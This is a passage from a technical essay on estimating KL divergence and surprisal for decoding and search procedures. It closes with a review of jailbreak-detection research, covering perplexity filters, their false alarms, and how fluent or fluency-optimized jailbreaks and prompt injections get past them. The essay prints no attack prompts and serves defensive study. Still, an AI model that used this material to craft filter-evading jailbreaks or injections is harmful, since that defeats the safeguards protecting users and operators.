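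KL divergence can also be estimated by training a model to imitate the search, which is called distillation. In the robust decoding experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the search's responses to 16,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model has explicit token probabilities, so they could estimate its KL divergence by sampling 16 responses per prompt, and got 8.5 nats. The search's own divergence may differ, because the fine-tuned model imitated it imperfectly, with a worst-case score of 1.00 compared with 1.27 for the search.

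A distilled model can nevertheless give a guaranteed lower bound, if the experimenter averages over the search's outputs instead of the model's. Writing m for the distilled model's distribution,

average over search outputs of ln[ m(y)/p(y) ] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖m).

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side never exceeds the search's true divergence. The bound gets tighter as the copy improves. The experimenter has to average over outputs that were not in the copy's training data, since a copy that had memorized them would inflate the average. This method works for any search that can produce enough outputs to train on. For the 16-token search, it would give a lower bound to compare with the 27.7-nat upper bound.

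The same experiments also show that KL divergence and score can be only loosely related across methods. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the two scores had an estimated divergence of 336 nats but a worst-case score of only 0.78.

### Trees whose branches come from the base model

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search don't finalize one block before starting the next, so the chain-rule proof doesn't apply to them directly. A cruder argument applies if every branch of the tree is a plain sample from the base model. The derivation below is not taken from a paper.

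Suppose the software can draw at most k continuations at any node and goes at most D levels deep. Imagine that it draws the entire tree in advance, with k children at every node, before it looks at any scores. This full tree has N = kᴰ leaves, each a complete answer. The path from the root to any given leaf consists of successive samples from the base model, so each leaf taken by itself is an ordinary draw from p. The leaves are not independent, because neighbours share text, but the argument doesn't need independence. The search can return y only if at least one leaf equals y, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the individual leaves:

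q(y) ≤ N · p(y).

The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the KL divergence at most ln N.

The count has to include branches that the search never expands. A search with 64 rollouts completes only 64 programs, but the scores determine which 64, and they would have led the search elsewhere if the early branches had been different. In the earlier example of an answer chosen in two halves, the search generated only ten answers' worth of text, but the density ratio was 91, just under the bound of 100 set by the number of leaves in the full tree. With four children per node and ten levels, the full tree has about a million leaves, so the ceiling is 13.9 nats, compared with 4.2 nats if only the 64 completed programs were counted.

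The bound doesn't depend on the beam's width. If every partial program gets k extensions, a wider beam expands more of the full tree but doesn't change the tree's size. Width can still affect the true divergence, because a wider beam is more likely to find the best leaf.

For blockwise best-of-k, the tree count gives a bound of ln k per block, which is looser than the chain-rule bound. With 16 blocks and k = 16, the tree count gives 44.4 nats and the chain rule gives 29.4. But the tree count also limits the probability of each individual output. If the base model writes a particular faulty program once in a billion attempts, a search over a tree with a million leaves returns it in at most one run in a thousand, whatever the scorer rewards.

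If the software discards duplicate branches and draws again, the redraws count as additional children. The argument fails if the prompt changes during the search, for example because the software adds feedback on failed attempts. It also fails for beam searches that list the most probable next tokens instead of sampling. A fully deterministic search of that kind always returns the same output, so its KL divergence is that output's surprisal under the base model.

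### Monte Carlo tree search as a regularized problem

Monte Carlo tree search records how often it visits each branch. These visit counts allow a more specific calculation than counting leaves, which ignores what a particular search did. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, the distribution of visits at a node approximates the solution of an optimization problem. That problem balances a high expected score against a penalty for departing from the network's move probabilities. A similar result holds for UCT, an older search rule.

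A short calculation shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose a node has m branches. For branch a, let π(a) be the probability that the model gives it, Q(a) its average score so far and n(a) its number of visits, and let N now stand for the total number of visits. AlphaZero's rule goes down the branch with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where c is a constant that controls exploration. Each visit to a branch shrinks its bonus, so after many visits the totals for the different branches are roughly equal. Write v(a) = (1 + n(a))/(m + N) for the share of visits and λ for c√N/(m + N). Equal totals then mean that Q(a) + λ·π(a)/v(a) has the same value for every branch. This is exactly the condition for the shares v to maximize

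Σ v(a)·Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖v).

The penalty weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search moves further from the model's probabilities. The penalty is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, but once the visit counts are known, the divergence at that node can be computed in either direction.

For example, suppose three branches have model probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and fixed average scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and c is 1.25. The formula predicts that after 16 visits the third branch has 70% of the visits, and the divergence of the visit shares from the model is 1.05 nats. After 64 visits, these figures are 83% and 1.47 nats. The divergence approaches a limit of 2.30 nats, the third branch's surprisal under the model.

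These divergences are for single nodes, but they can be used to bound the divergence for a whole answer if the software picks each step at random in proportion to the visit counts. A control that runs the same search but picks each branch with the model's probability, instead of using the visit counts, produces outputs that follow the base model exactly. The two procedures differ only in their picks, so the KL divergence between their complete histories is the expected sum of the node divergences along the path the search chooses. By the data-processing inequality, keeping only the final output can't increase the KL divergence. Averaging the sum of node divergences over many runs therefore estimates an upper bound on the search's divergence from the base model.

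Many programs instead take the most visited branch every time. The divergence at each node is then the surprisal of the branch taken, and these add up to the surprisal of the whole answer. Average surprisal is an upper bound on KL divergence for any search, so using the visit counts doesn't give a tighter bound in this case.

Language-model searches also often lack branch probabilities, because they sample k continuations and treat them as equally good starting points. The control then picks uniformly among the k continuations, and each level contributes ln k minus the entropy of the visit shares. This contribution is close to zero when the search spreads its visits evenly, and when nearly all visits go to one branch it approaches ln k, the value the full-tree count uses at every level.

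### Bounds from both sides

A ceiling by itself leaves open whether a search has drifted a long way or hardly at all. For some randomized searches it is possible to compute a floor from the search's own calculations as well. The general idea is to guess the history that led to an output. Let r(h|y) be any distribution that proposes possible histories for a given y. Then the ratio

q(h, y) / r(h|y)

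equals q(y) on average when r supplies the histories. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the mean logarithm of this ratio is at most ln q(y). If h is instead the real history of a run that ended in y, the inequality reverses, and the mean logarithm is at least ln q(y). Subtracting ln p(y) and averaging over the search's outputs turns these two results into a floor and a ceiling for the KL divergence. The gap between them depends on how well r guesses.

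There is no obvious way to guess the discarded branches of an ordinary tree search well. Sequential Monte Carlo, a randomized relative of beam search, is more convenient. It keeps a population of n partial answers, called particles. At each step it extends every particle with a sample from the base model and weights it according to how much its predicted score improved. It then resamples the population in proportion to the weights, so promising particles get copied and weak ones tend to disappear. Finally, it returns one finished particle, again chosen in proportion to weight.

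The procedure targets a distribution proportional to p(y)·e^(βs(y)), where s is the final score and β sets how strongly high scores are favored. Beirami and colleagues note that this form is the exact solution to maximizing reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. With a finite population, the procedure only approximates the target, so the KL divergence of its outputs differs somewhat from the target's.

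The guessing distribution for this procedure is a pinned run: the software repeats the search with y fixed as one of the surviving particles throughout and generates the others as usual. With this choice the ratio simplifies. Every run already computes the average weight at each step, and the product of these averages, Ẑ, estimates the target's normalizing constant. The quantity to average is

β·s(y) − ln Ẑ.

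Averaging it over ordinary runs gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the search and the base model, and averaging it over pinned runs, with y taken from the search's outputs, gives a lower bound. Neither average requires summing over histories.

The three-answer example is small enough to check by hand. With two particles, complete answers instead of blocks, and β = 1, the search is soft best-of-2 at a temperature of 1, and its true divergence is 0.037 nats. The ordinary runs give an upper bound of 0.086 nats. The pinned runs give a lower bound of −0.022 nats, which adds no information because the divergence can't be negative. Averaging the ratio over several pinned runs before taking the logarithm raises the lower bound. Using more particles also brings the two bounds closer together, and in this example both approach 0.30 nats, the divergence of the target distribution.

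The method works much better when selection is gentle than when it is strict. As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n, and the upper bound rises to ln n, which is about one nat too high for large n. The lower bound falls without limit, because some pinned runs contain a competitor that outscores y, and y could not have won those runs under strict selection. A beam search that always keeps its top b candidates has the same problem.

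### Evolutionary search and the neutral run

All the upper bounds so far compare picking by score with picking at random. If a blockwise search picks one of its k blocks at random, or a tree search picks a random leaf, the output is an ordinary sample from the base model, so the divergence measures only the effect of picking by score. In evolutionary search, the divergence also includes the effect of changing the prompt every round, which moves the outputs away from the answers to the original prompt even when picking is random.

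A neutral run measures against this moving background. It uses the same prompts, the same number of candidates and the same number of generations, but picks the survivors at random. Suppose each generation produces k candidates and keeps one. Given everything that has happened so far, the neutral run and the scored run prompt the model identically and draw their candidates from the same distribution. Only the pick differs. The neutral run picks any given candidate with probability 1/k, and the scored run picks it with probability at most 1, so one generation can multiply the probability of a history by at most k. After T generations the factor is at most kᵀ. Writing ν for the neutral run's output distribution and discarding the histories as before,

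KL(q‖ν) ≤ T · ln k.

If only the survivor carries over and the software picks strictly by rank among the new candidates, the blockwise proof tightens this bound to ln k − (k−1)/k per generation. A real system may pick in other ways, and each pick can add to the divergence. Choosing a parent from a database of 100 programs adds at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Returning the best of all M programs at the end adds at most ln M if the neutral run returns one of them at random.

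The ceiling is informative for short runs. With five generations of four candidates each, it is 6.9 nats. With a thousand generations of ten candidates each, it is 2,303 nats, which is too high to be useful because a 300-token program has a surprisal of only 300 nats if the base model averages about one nat per token.

Relative to the base model, the search's drift splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖ν) + average over search outputs of ln[ ν(y)/p(y) ].

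The bound on selection covers only the first part. The second part comes from re-prompting and can be substantial even without selection. Suppose that, given any of the three programs as a parent, the model copies it with probability 0.8 and writes each of the other two with probability 0.1. After many generations without selection, each program appears a third of the time. C's share has risen from 10% to 33%, and the outputs have a KL divergence of 0.24 nats from the base model.

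The second part is hard to measure because ν(y) is also a sum over histories. Estimating the neutral run's own divergence, KL(ν‖p), would not solve this, because it averages ln(ν/p) over neutral outputs. The decomposition needs the average over selected outputs, which may be exactly the ones that re-prompting makes much more likely. Mudgal and colleagues face a milder version of this problem when they run blockwise search on top of a fine-tuned model. They report a total of about 5 nats, with 2.5 from the fine-tuning and 2.5 from the search. Adding the two is exact only if selection leaves the average log ratio between the fine-tuned and original models unchanged.

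The neutral run also misses some of the scorer's influence. When the prompt includes the scores of earlier programs, as in ThetaEvolve, a capable model can use them to deliberately write a better program, even in the neutral run. This improvement counts as background, not as selection, even though it depends on the scorer. To separate it from other background change, an experimenter could add a second control that hides or shuffles the scores in the prompt. With agents that run their own experiments between evaluations, as in AgenticEvolve, the share of optimization that happens outside the selection step is likely to be larger still.

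Although the total can't be computed, simple counting gives a floor for it. Choose some yes-or-no property of the output in advance, such as whether the program prints duplicate edges. If the property appears in a fraction f of search outputs and a fraction g of comparison outputs, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

KL ≥ f · ln(f/g) + (1−f) · ln[ (1−f)/(1−g) ].

If 80% of evolved programs print duplicate edges and 5% of neutral ones do, selection accounts for at least 1.9 nats of KL divergence. The same inequality can compare search outputs directly with base-model samples, so re-prompting is not a problem. The number of samples limits how high a lower bound it can establish. Suppose nearly every search output has the property and none of 10,000 base-model samples does. Then, with 95% confidence, the property's base rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and the KL divergence is at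 least about 8.1 nats. A lower bound of 20 nats would require about 1.5 billion samples.

This table collects the methods. "Upper" and "lower" refer to bounds on the KL divergence from the base model unless stated otherwise.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Searches it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | The probability of each sampled output under the search and the base model | Unbiased estimate | Tokenwise guided sampling; distilled or fine-tuned models |
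| Rao-Blackwellized estimator | Full next-token distributions of both | Unbiased estimate with no more variance, usually less | The same |
| Blockwise formula | k and the average number of blocks | Upper bound | Blockwise best-of-k |
| Ranking against fresh draws | Extra scored continuations at every block | Estimate with some bias | Blockwise best-of-k |
| Full-tree count | The maximum number of children per node and the maximum depth | Upper bound, also on the density ratio | Beam and tree search with sampled branches and a fixed prompt |
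| Visit counts | Visit shares and the model's branch probabilities | Upper bound | Monte Carlo tree search that picks steps in proportion to visits |
| Pinned reruns | Weights from ordinary runs and from reruns with the output fixed | Upper and lower bounds | Sequential Monte Carlo, including soft best-of-n |
| Distilled copy | A model trained on search outputs, and fresh outputs to test it on | Lower bound | Any search that can produce many outputs |
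| Frequency of a chosen property | Many outputs from the search and from the base model | Lower bound | Any search |
| Neutral run | The number of generations and of candidates per pick | Upper bound relative to the neutral run only | Evolutionary search |

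## What does the likelihood of a single output reveal?

Estimating the KL divergence of a tree or evolutionary search takes many runs. Someone who receives one finished answer usually can't rerun the search, but they can compute the answer's surprisal by passing the text through the base model once. Both numbers are in nats and both compare outputs with the base model, so surprisal might look like a cheap estimate of the divergence. An exact identity connects the two:

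KL(q‖p) = average surprisal of the search's outputs − entropy of the search's outputs.

The divergence of the search's output distribution q from the base model p is the average of ln[q(y)/p(y)] over the search's outputs. It equals the average surprisal, −ln p(y), minus the entropy of q, which measures how varied those outputs are. For best-of-4 on programs A, B and C, the average surprisal is 1.49 nats and the entropy is 0.97 nats, so the divergence is 0.52 nats.

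### When the two numbers coincide

A deterministic search has zero entropy, so its divergence from the base model equals the surprisal of the one text it returns. The simplest example is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If the greedy answer to a prompt has 200 tokens and averages 0.2 nats a token, greedy decoding has a divergence of 40 nats, while best-of-1,000 has at most 5.9. Yet if ordinary samples from the same model average 0.5 nats a token, or 100 nats in total, the greedy text is much more predictable than those samples.

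Greedy decoding's divergence of 40 nats reflects lost variety. The base model gives the greedy answer a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, while greedy decoding gives it a probability of 1 and makes every other answer impossible. KL divergence includes this concentration in full, whatever caused it. A program that draws one ordinary answer, saves it and always returns it has a divergence of about 100 nats, even though no scorer selected the answer. The same is true of a sampler with a fixed random seed.

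Best-of-n becomes deterministic only when n is so large that almost every run finds the same top-scoring answer. If that answer has a surprisal of 100 nats, this takes more than 10⁴³ samples. At any practical n, best-of-n outputs still vary when answers are long.

### How far selection can move the surprisal

Ordinary answers to one prompt also differ in surprisal. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, show how to compute the spread from the next-token distributions along a text. Each distribution has an entropy, which is the next token's expected surprisal, and a standard deviation around it. The variance of the total is the sum of the squared standard deviations. If every token has a standard deviation of 1 nat and the deviations are independent, the total for 200 tokens has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 nats. With an expected total of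 100 nats, most ordinary answers then lie within two standard deviations, between about 72 and 128 nats. The real spread may be wider, because the entropies depend on the path the text takes.

How much best-of-1,000 changes the average surprisal depends on whether the scorer favours probable or improbable text. Suppose score and surprisal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and surprisal has a standard deviation of about 14 nats. The best of 1,000 draws scores on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the average surprisal shifts by about 46ρ nats. Mroueh's limit of σ·√(2·KL) applies to surprisal as well as to scores, and it limits this shift to 49 nats for any selection with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

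| Procedure | Average surprisal (nats) | Entropy of outputs (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Best-of-1,000, score unrelated to likelihood | 100 | 94 | 5.9 |
| Best-of-1,000, score favours improbable text (ρ = 1) | 146 | 140 | 5.9 |
| Best-of-1,000, score is the model's own likelihood (ρ = −1) | 54 | 48 | 5.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 40 | 0 | 40 |

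The three best-of-1,000 searches apply equally strong selection, but their typical outputs differ by up to 92 nats. Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. With a correlation of 0.3, the average surprisal rises from 100 to 114 nats, and about one ordinary answer in six is at least that improbable. Even a surprisal of 146 nats wouldn't show that a search had selected the text, since a human author, a different model or a higher sampling temperature could also have produced it.

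The likelihood of a single output under the base model doesn't show how strongly a search selected for it. For example, best-of-n changes the probabilities of two answers at the same score quantile by the same factor, even if one has a surprisal of 80 nats and the other 120.

### The typical set

A surprisal of 100 nats corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In this example, almost every ordinary answer is about that improbable, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all of the probability. Such a low probability is therefore not evidence that an answer is unusual.

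*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.08%. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is about 160 times less probable, but there are 38,760 such sequences. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for more than 53% of the probability. The surprisal of 20 heads is 7.1 nats, while that of a sequence with 14 heads is 12.2 nats, which is also the entropy of the 20 flips.

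The typical set consists of the outputs whose surprisal is close to the entropy. The usual definition divides both by the length. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) compares the totals instead, because it deals with distributions over texts of different lengths. An output can fall outside the set by being too probable or too improbable. A run of 20 heads is about three standard deviations too probable, and a run of 200 heads about nine. The greedy answer's surprisal of 40 nats is about four standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers, so a sampler would almost never produce an answer this predictable.

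When the entropy is very low, the most probable output can be typical, as with a short factual question that has one obvious answer. *Making the Most of your Model* also reports cases where atypical text is helpful, so falling outside the typical set isn't necessarily a defect.

The classical theorem about typical sets assumes a stationary source, whose statistics don't change over time, and language models don't meet its conditions. Mudireddy and colleagues prove a version without this assumption. As a text from a model gets longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the text. They tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and texts that the models generated stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. Other texts deviated further for reasons unrelated to search. For Llama, a recent magazine article and a text by another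 model were several standard deviations less probable than predicted, while excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations more probable because Llama had memorized them.

This theorem's baseline is the model's entropy along the text itself, which can differ greatly from the average surprisal of ordinary samples when the text is repetitive. Suppose an answer repeats one phrase for 200 tokens and the model gives each next token a probability of 0.99. Its total surprisal is 2 nats, about seven standard deviations below ordinary answers, which average 100 nats. But the entropy along the loop is only about 11 nats in total if the remaining 1% goes to a single token. The text's surprisal is just 1.4 standard deviations below that baseline, so the text would count as typical. Fresh samples for the same prompt are a better baseline for catching such a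 loop.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two claims about the most probable text. The first is that a random draw almost never produces it, which the coin example shows by arithmetic. The second is that people wouldn't want it. That claim is empirical, and most of the evidence comes from searches that use the model's own probability as the score.

### Searches that find text that is too probable

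In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote an exact search for a translation model's most probable output, which beam search only approximates. Adding a token can only lower the probability of a partial translation, so their program safely discards any that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

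The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, had a BLEU score of 2.1. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, even though it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

Length explains most of this. The probability of a long translation is a product of many factors below 1, while an empty translation needs only the end marker. A good 40-token translation that averages 0.3 nats a token has a surprisal of 12 nats, so the empty translation is more probable if the model gives an immediate end marker a probability above 6 in a million. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, slightly above beam search's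 37.0.

These results show that a stronger search can drift less by both measures. Exact search is deterministic and returns the text with the lowest surprisal, so no deterministic search can have a lower KL divergence. It also optimized its proxy score, the model's probability, more thoroughly than beam search did, but its translations were far worse. A check for improbable outputs would not have flagged them. Widening the beam has a similar but milder effect. In one experiment in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

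Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain why a narrow beam does better. They prove that beam search gives the same result as an exact search with an extra penalty on the way surprisal is distributed over the text. For greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, the penalty is the sum over tokens of

(surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²,

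with a weight that goes to infinity. An empty translation has all its surprisal in one unlikely token, so it incurs a huge penalty. In their translation experiments, a more even spread of surprisal correlated strongly with higher BLEU. Two texts with the same total surprisal can therefore differ in quality because of where the surprising tokens are.

In open-ended writing, outputs with too high a probability are usually repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens and compared the continuations with the human originals. The nats per token below are the natural logarithms of the paper's perplexities.

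| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Passages stuck in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.7% |
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.3% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.2% |

A 200-token greedy passage at this rate has a surprisal of about 81 nats, so the KL divergence of greedy decoding is also about 81 nats. A human passage of the same length has a surprisal of about 500 nats. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so a search for probable text is unlikely to leave a loop. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) offers the explanation that each repetition of a phrase carries less information than the last.

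Plain sampling, by contrast, produced passages that were less probable than human text and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of individually unlikely tokens that the model collectively gives too much probability. Text that is typical of a model can therefore differ from typical human writing. Ahmed and Singh discuss a theoretical reason, which is that even if a model's next-token probabilities are close to the true ones, the gap between the entropy of its own long texts and its average surprisal on human text can grow without limit as texts get longer.

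Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured the point at which higher likelihood stops improving text quality. Crowdworkers rated 100 continuations from GPT-2 at many levels of likelihood. Ratings improved as surprisal fell to about 58 nats, or 1.9 nats a token for 30-token texts, and worsened as it fell further. The researchers call this the likelihood trap. In one of their examples, a continuation about an American football team with a surprisal of 74 nats read normally, while one with 14 nats repeated the prompt. A search for high likelihood moves directly towards a region that plain sampling rarely reaches, since less than 0.5% of the model's own samples had a surprisal below the turning point.

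Another set of human ratings is consistent with this. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) compared stories and summaries from several decoding methods and used 100 samples per prompt to estimate the model's entropy. The surprisal of human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around this estimate, while the worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. The clustering can't be taken as a general law about quality, because the comparison included greedy and beam search, which produce many over-probable texts, but no method that searched for improbable text with a high score from another scorer.

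More recently, Ahmed and Singh have treated the problem as one of unreliable probabilities. They adjust each token's probability according to the model's expected uncertainty over the next few tokens. They fit the strength of the adjustment so that the average uncertainty matches that of reference text. They report better ratings from a language model judge for stories and summaries, and higher accuracy in mathematics.

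*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies beam search for mathematical reasoning, where the over-probable output may be a wrong step in a solution instead of a loop. Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model's probabilities more reliable for the kinds of steps those solutions contain. The model gives some other steps too high a probability, by chance or for lack of training, and beam search selects those steps and builds on them. This is close to the regressional effect in Goodhart's law, with the model's own likelihood as the noisy proxy. To correct it, the paper adds a training term that raises the model's confidence in the demonstrated solutions, and it reports improved beam search results for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

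### Auditing a procedure and auditing an answer

KL divergence is the right quantity for auditing a search procedure. For a deterministic search, one pass through the base model gives the exact value for each prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the overall figure. Comparing that figure with the divergence of a randomized search can mislead, because the deterministic figure includes the effect of always returning the same output for a given prompt. Reporting the average surprisal alongside the divergence makes this effect visible. In the 200-token example, greedy decoding has an average surprisal of 40 nats and a divergence of 40 nats, while best-of-1,000 with a score unrelated to likelihood has an average surprisal of 100 nats and a divergence of 5.9 nats.

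Surprisal is the appropriate measure for a single delivered answer, but it needs a comparison group. An auditor can draw about 100 answers to the original prompt from the base model and compare their surprisal with that of the delivered answer. Surprisal far below the group's suggests a loop, a memorized passage or a search for high likelihood. Surprisal far above it suggests that the text came from somewhere else or that the scorer favoured unusual wording. A value in the middle is compatible with any amount of selection by a scorer that ignores likelihood. Mudireddy and colleagues propose thresholds of this kind for detecting machine-written text, which is a different task from measuring how hard a search has optimized.

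The auditor also has to decide how to treat length. In the translation example, the empty output could have a surprisal just under 12 nats, lower than the good translation's. But because it consists of one very unlikely token, its perplexity is above 100,000, compared with 1.35 for the good translation. The empty output therefore looks too probable when judged by total surprisal but too improbable when judged by perplexity, so it helps to compute both and to compare answers of similar length.

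Sampling settings also affect the result. Many applications cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. If the auditor includes that cut-off in the definition of the base model, an answer containing an excluded token has infinite surprisal, and a search that can return it has infinite KL divergence. Using the model's full distribution avoids this, but the comparison samples must then come from the full distribution too. Under either definition, surprisal depends on the exact wording. Renaming the variables in a graph program, for example, can add many nats without changing the graph it prints.

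## Can a likelihood threshold detect optimized text?

Comparing an answer's surprisal with that of ordinary samples is useful only if optimization makes text unusually probable or improbable. The best-documented tests of this come from computer security research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand, and others run an optimizer, a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes the chatbot comply. The strings optimizers produced in 2023 mostly looked like gibberish, so researchers tried to detect them by their perplexity.

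### How a perplexity filter works

The filter runs the prompt through a language model, averages the surprisal over all tokens and converts the average to a perplexity. It flags the prompt if the perplexity exceeds a threshold. The usual way to choose a threshold is to score a large sample of ordinary prompts and pick a value that few of them exceed. The filter may need almost no extra computation because, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, a chatbot already computes token probabilities.

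Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short improbable stretch. Suppose a request has 15 tokens at 3 nats each, and an optimizer adds 20 tokens at 10 nats each. The average is 7 nats, a perplexity of about 1,100. If the same 20 tokens follow 500 tokens of ordinary prose, the average is 3.3 nats and the perplexity is 26, compared with 20 for the prose alone. A windowed filter avoids this by averaging over short stretches of, say, 10 tokens and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A window inside the added text has a perplexity of about 22,000 however long the prompt is. But a long prompt contains many windows, and one formula or foreign name can trigger the filter. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for adversarial text token by token.

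### Early results

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed perplexity filters on five small open models. They used an optimizer to generate 20-token strings and appended these to harmful requests. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without an added string, so none of those requests triggered the filter. Without any defence, one model complied with 96% of the modified requests and another with only 4%. At most 1% of the modified requests passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one.

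The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject so many legitimate requests and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of flagged prompts that are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the plain filter catches every attack, about 63 of every 64 flagged prompts are harmless.

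Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at the false alarms. They used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 optimized prompts and roughly 175,000 ordinary ones from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the optimized prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the optimized ones. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, and one rare word can raise the average over three or four tokens. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised perplexity. A few of the generated prompts still ended in the optimizer's starting text, a row of exclamation marks, and had perplexities below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these because they did not consider them real attacks.

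Length can help separate optimized prompts from ordinary ones, because optimized prompts are long and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity tend to be short. One classifier therefore uses both perplexity and length in tokens. It is a set of decision trees, so it can apply different perplexity cut-offs at different lengths. Its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best single threshold, a perplexity of about 1,000. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 optimized prompts in the test set but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities in the same range as ordinary text.

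### The 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences, including perplexity filtering, on jailbreaks written in fluent language. They ran 100 prompts, mostly from public sources such as forums, code repositories and academic papers, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the perplexity filter with a 10-token window at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

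The result is clear, but it rests on less evidence than the 3,000 records suggest. A prompt's perplexity depends on the prompt and the model that scores it, not on the threshold. If a single model did the scoring, the audit amounts to 100 texts, none of which exceeded even the lowest threshold. If those texts were a random sample, the detection rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. But they weren't a neutral sample. The paper defines a semantic jailbreak partly by having a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so the filter's near-total failure follows almost directly from the definition.

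Pratap and colleagues make the stronger claim that no threshold could work because the attacks had lower perplexity than the average benign prompt, but they report neither perplexity values nor a benign comparison sample. They also count 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic" without any signal above the threshold, and it is unclear how this relates to the zero detections. The audit does confirm what Alon and Kamfonas found with 23 prompts, using more prompts and newer models. Its adversary was not trying to evade the filter, and the prompts passed because they were written in normal language.

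People wrote these prompts without an optimizer, but the prompts were probably selected to some extent, because people are more likely to share a jailbreak that works. In that sense the collection resembles the output of a slow search in which humans write the candidates, and such a search can find effective text that is not improbable.

### What the filter responds to

The results above make sense if the filter responds to how a search generates candidates and what the search's score rewards. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a string of tokens picked uniformly at random has an average surprisal of at least 10.8 nats per token, so its perplexity is above 50,000. An optimizer that replaces tokens without regard to fluency explores mainly such strings, and its final output is still one of them. The filter detects that output, but it would also detect a random string that no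 one had optimized.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* compares how well perplexity filtering detects two kinds of optimized prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). The filter worked extremely well against an attack called Beam Search, which produces unreadable tokens, and poorly against one called Actor Critic, which produces readable text. Both attacks optimize, so optimization alone can't explain the difference. Neither can the beam search procedure, since beam search that scores candidates by likelihood finds text that is too predictable.

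A search can produce fluent text when its objective rewards fluency, so an attacker can add fluency to the objective to try to evade a filter. Jain and colleagues found that the optimizer available in 2023 quickly lost its effect as the weight on fluency grew, but they left open whether better optimizers would change this.

A search can also produce fluent text because of its proposal distribution, even if the objective ignores fluency. This is normally the case for best-of-n, blockwise search, and tree search with sampled branches, because the base model writes every candidate and the scorer only chooses among them. Since best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely, a filter flags its outputs at most n times as often as ordinary base model samples, whatever the scorer rewards.

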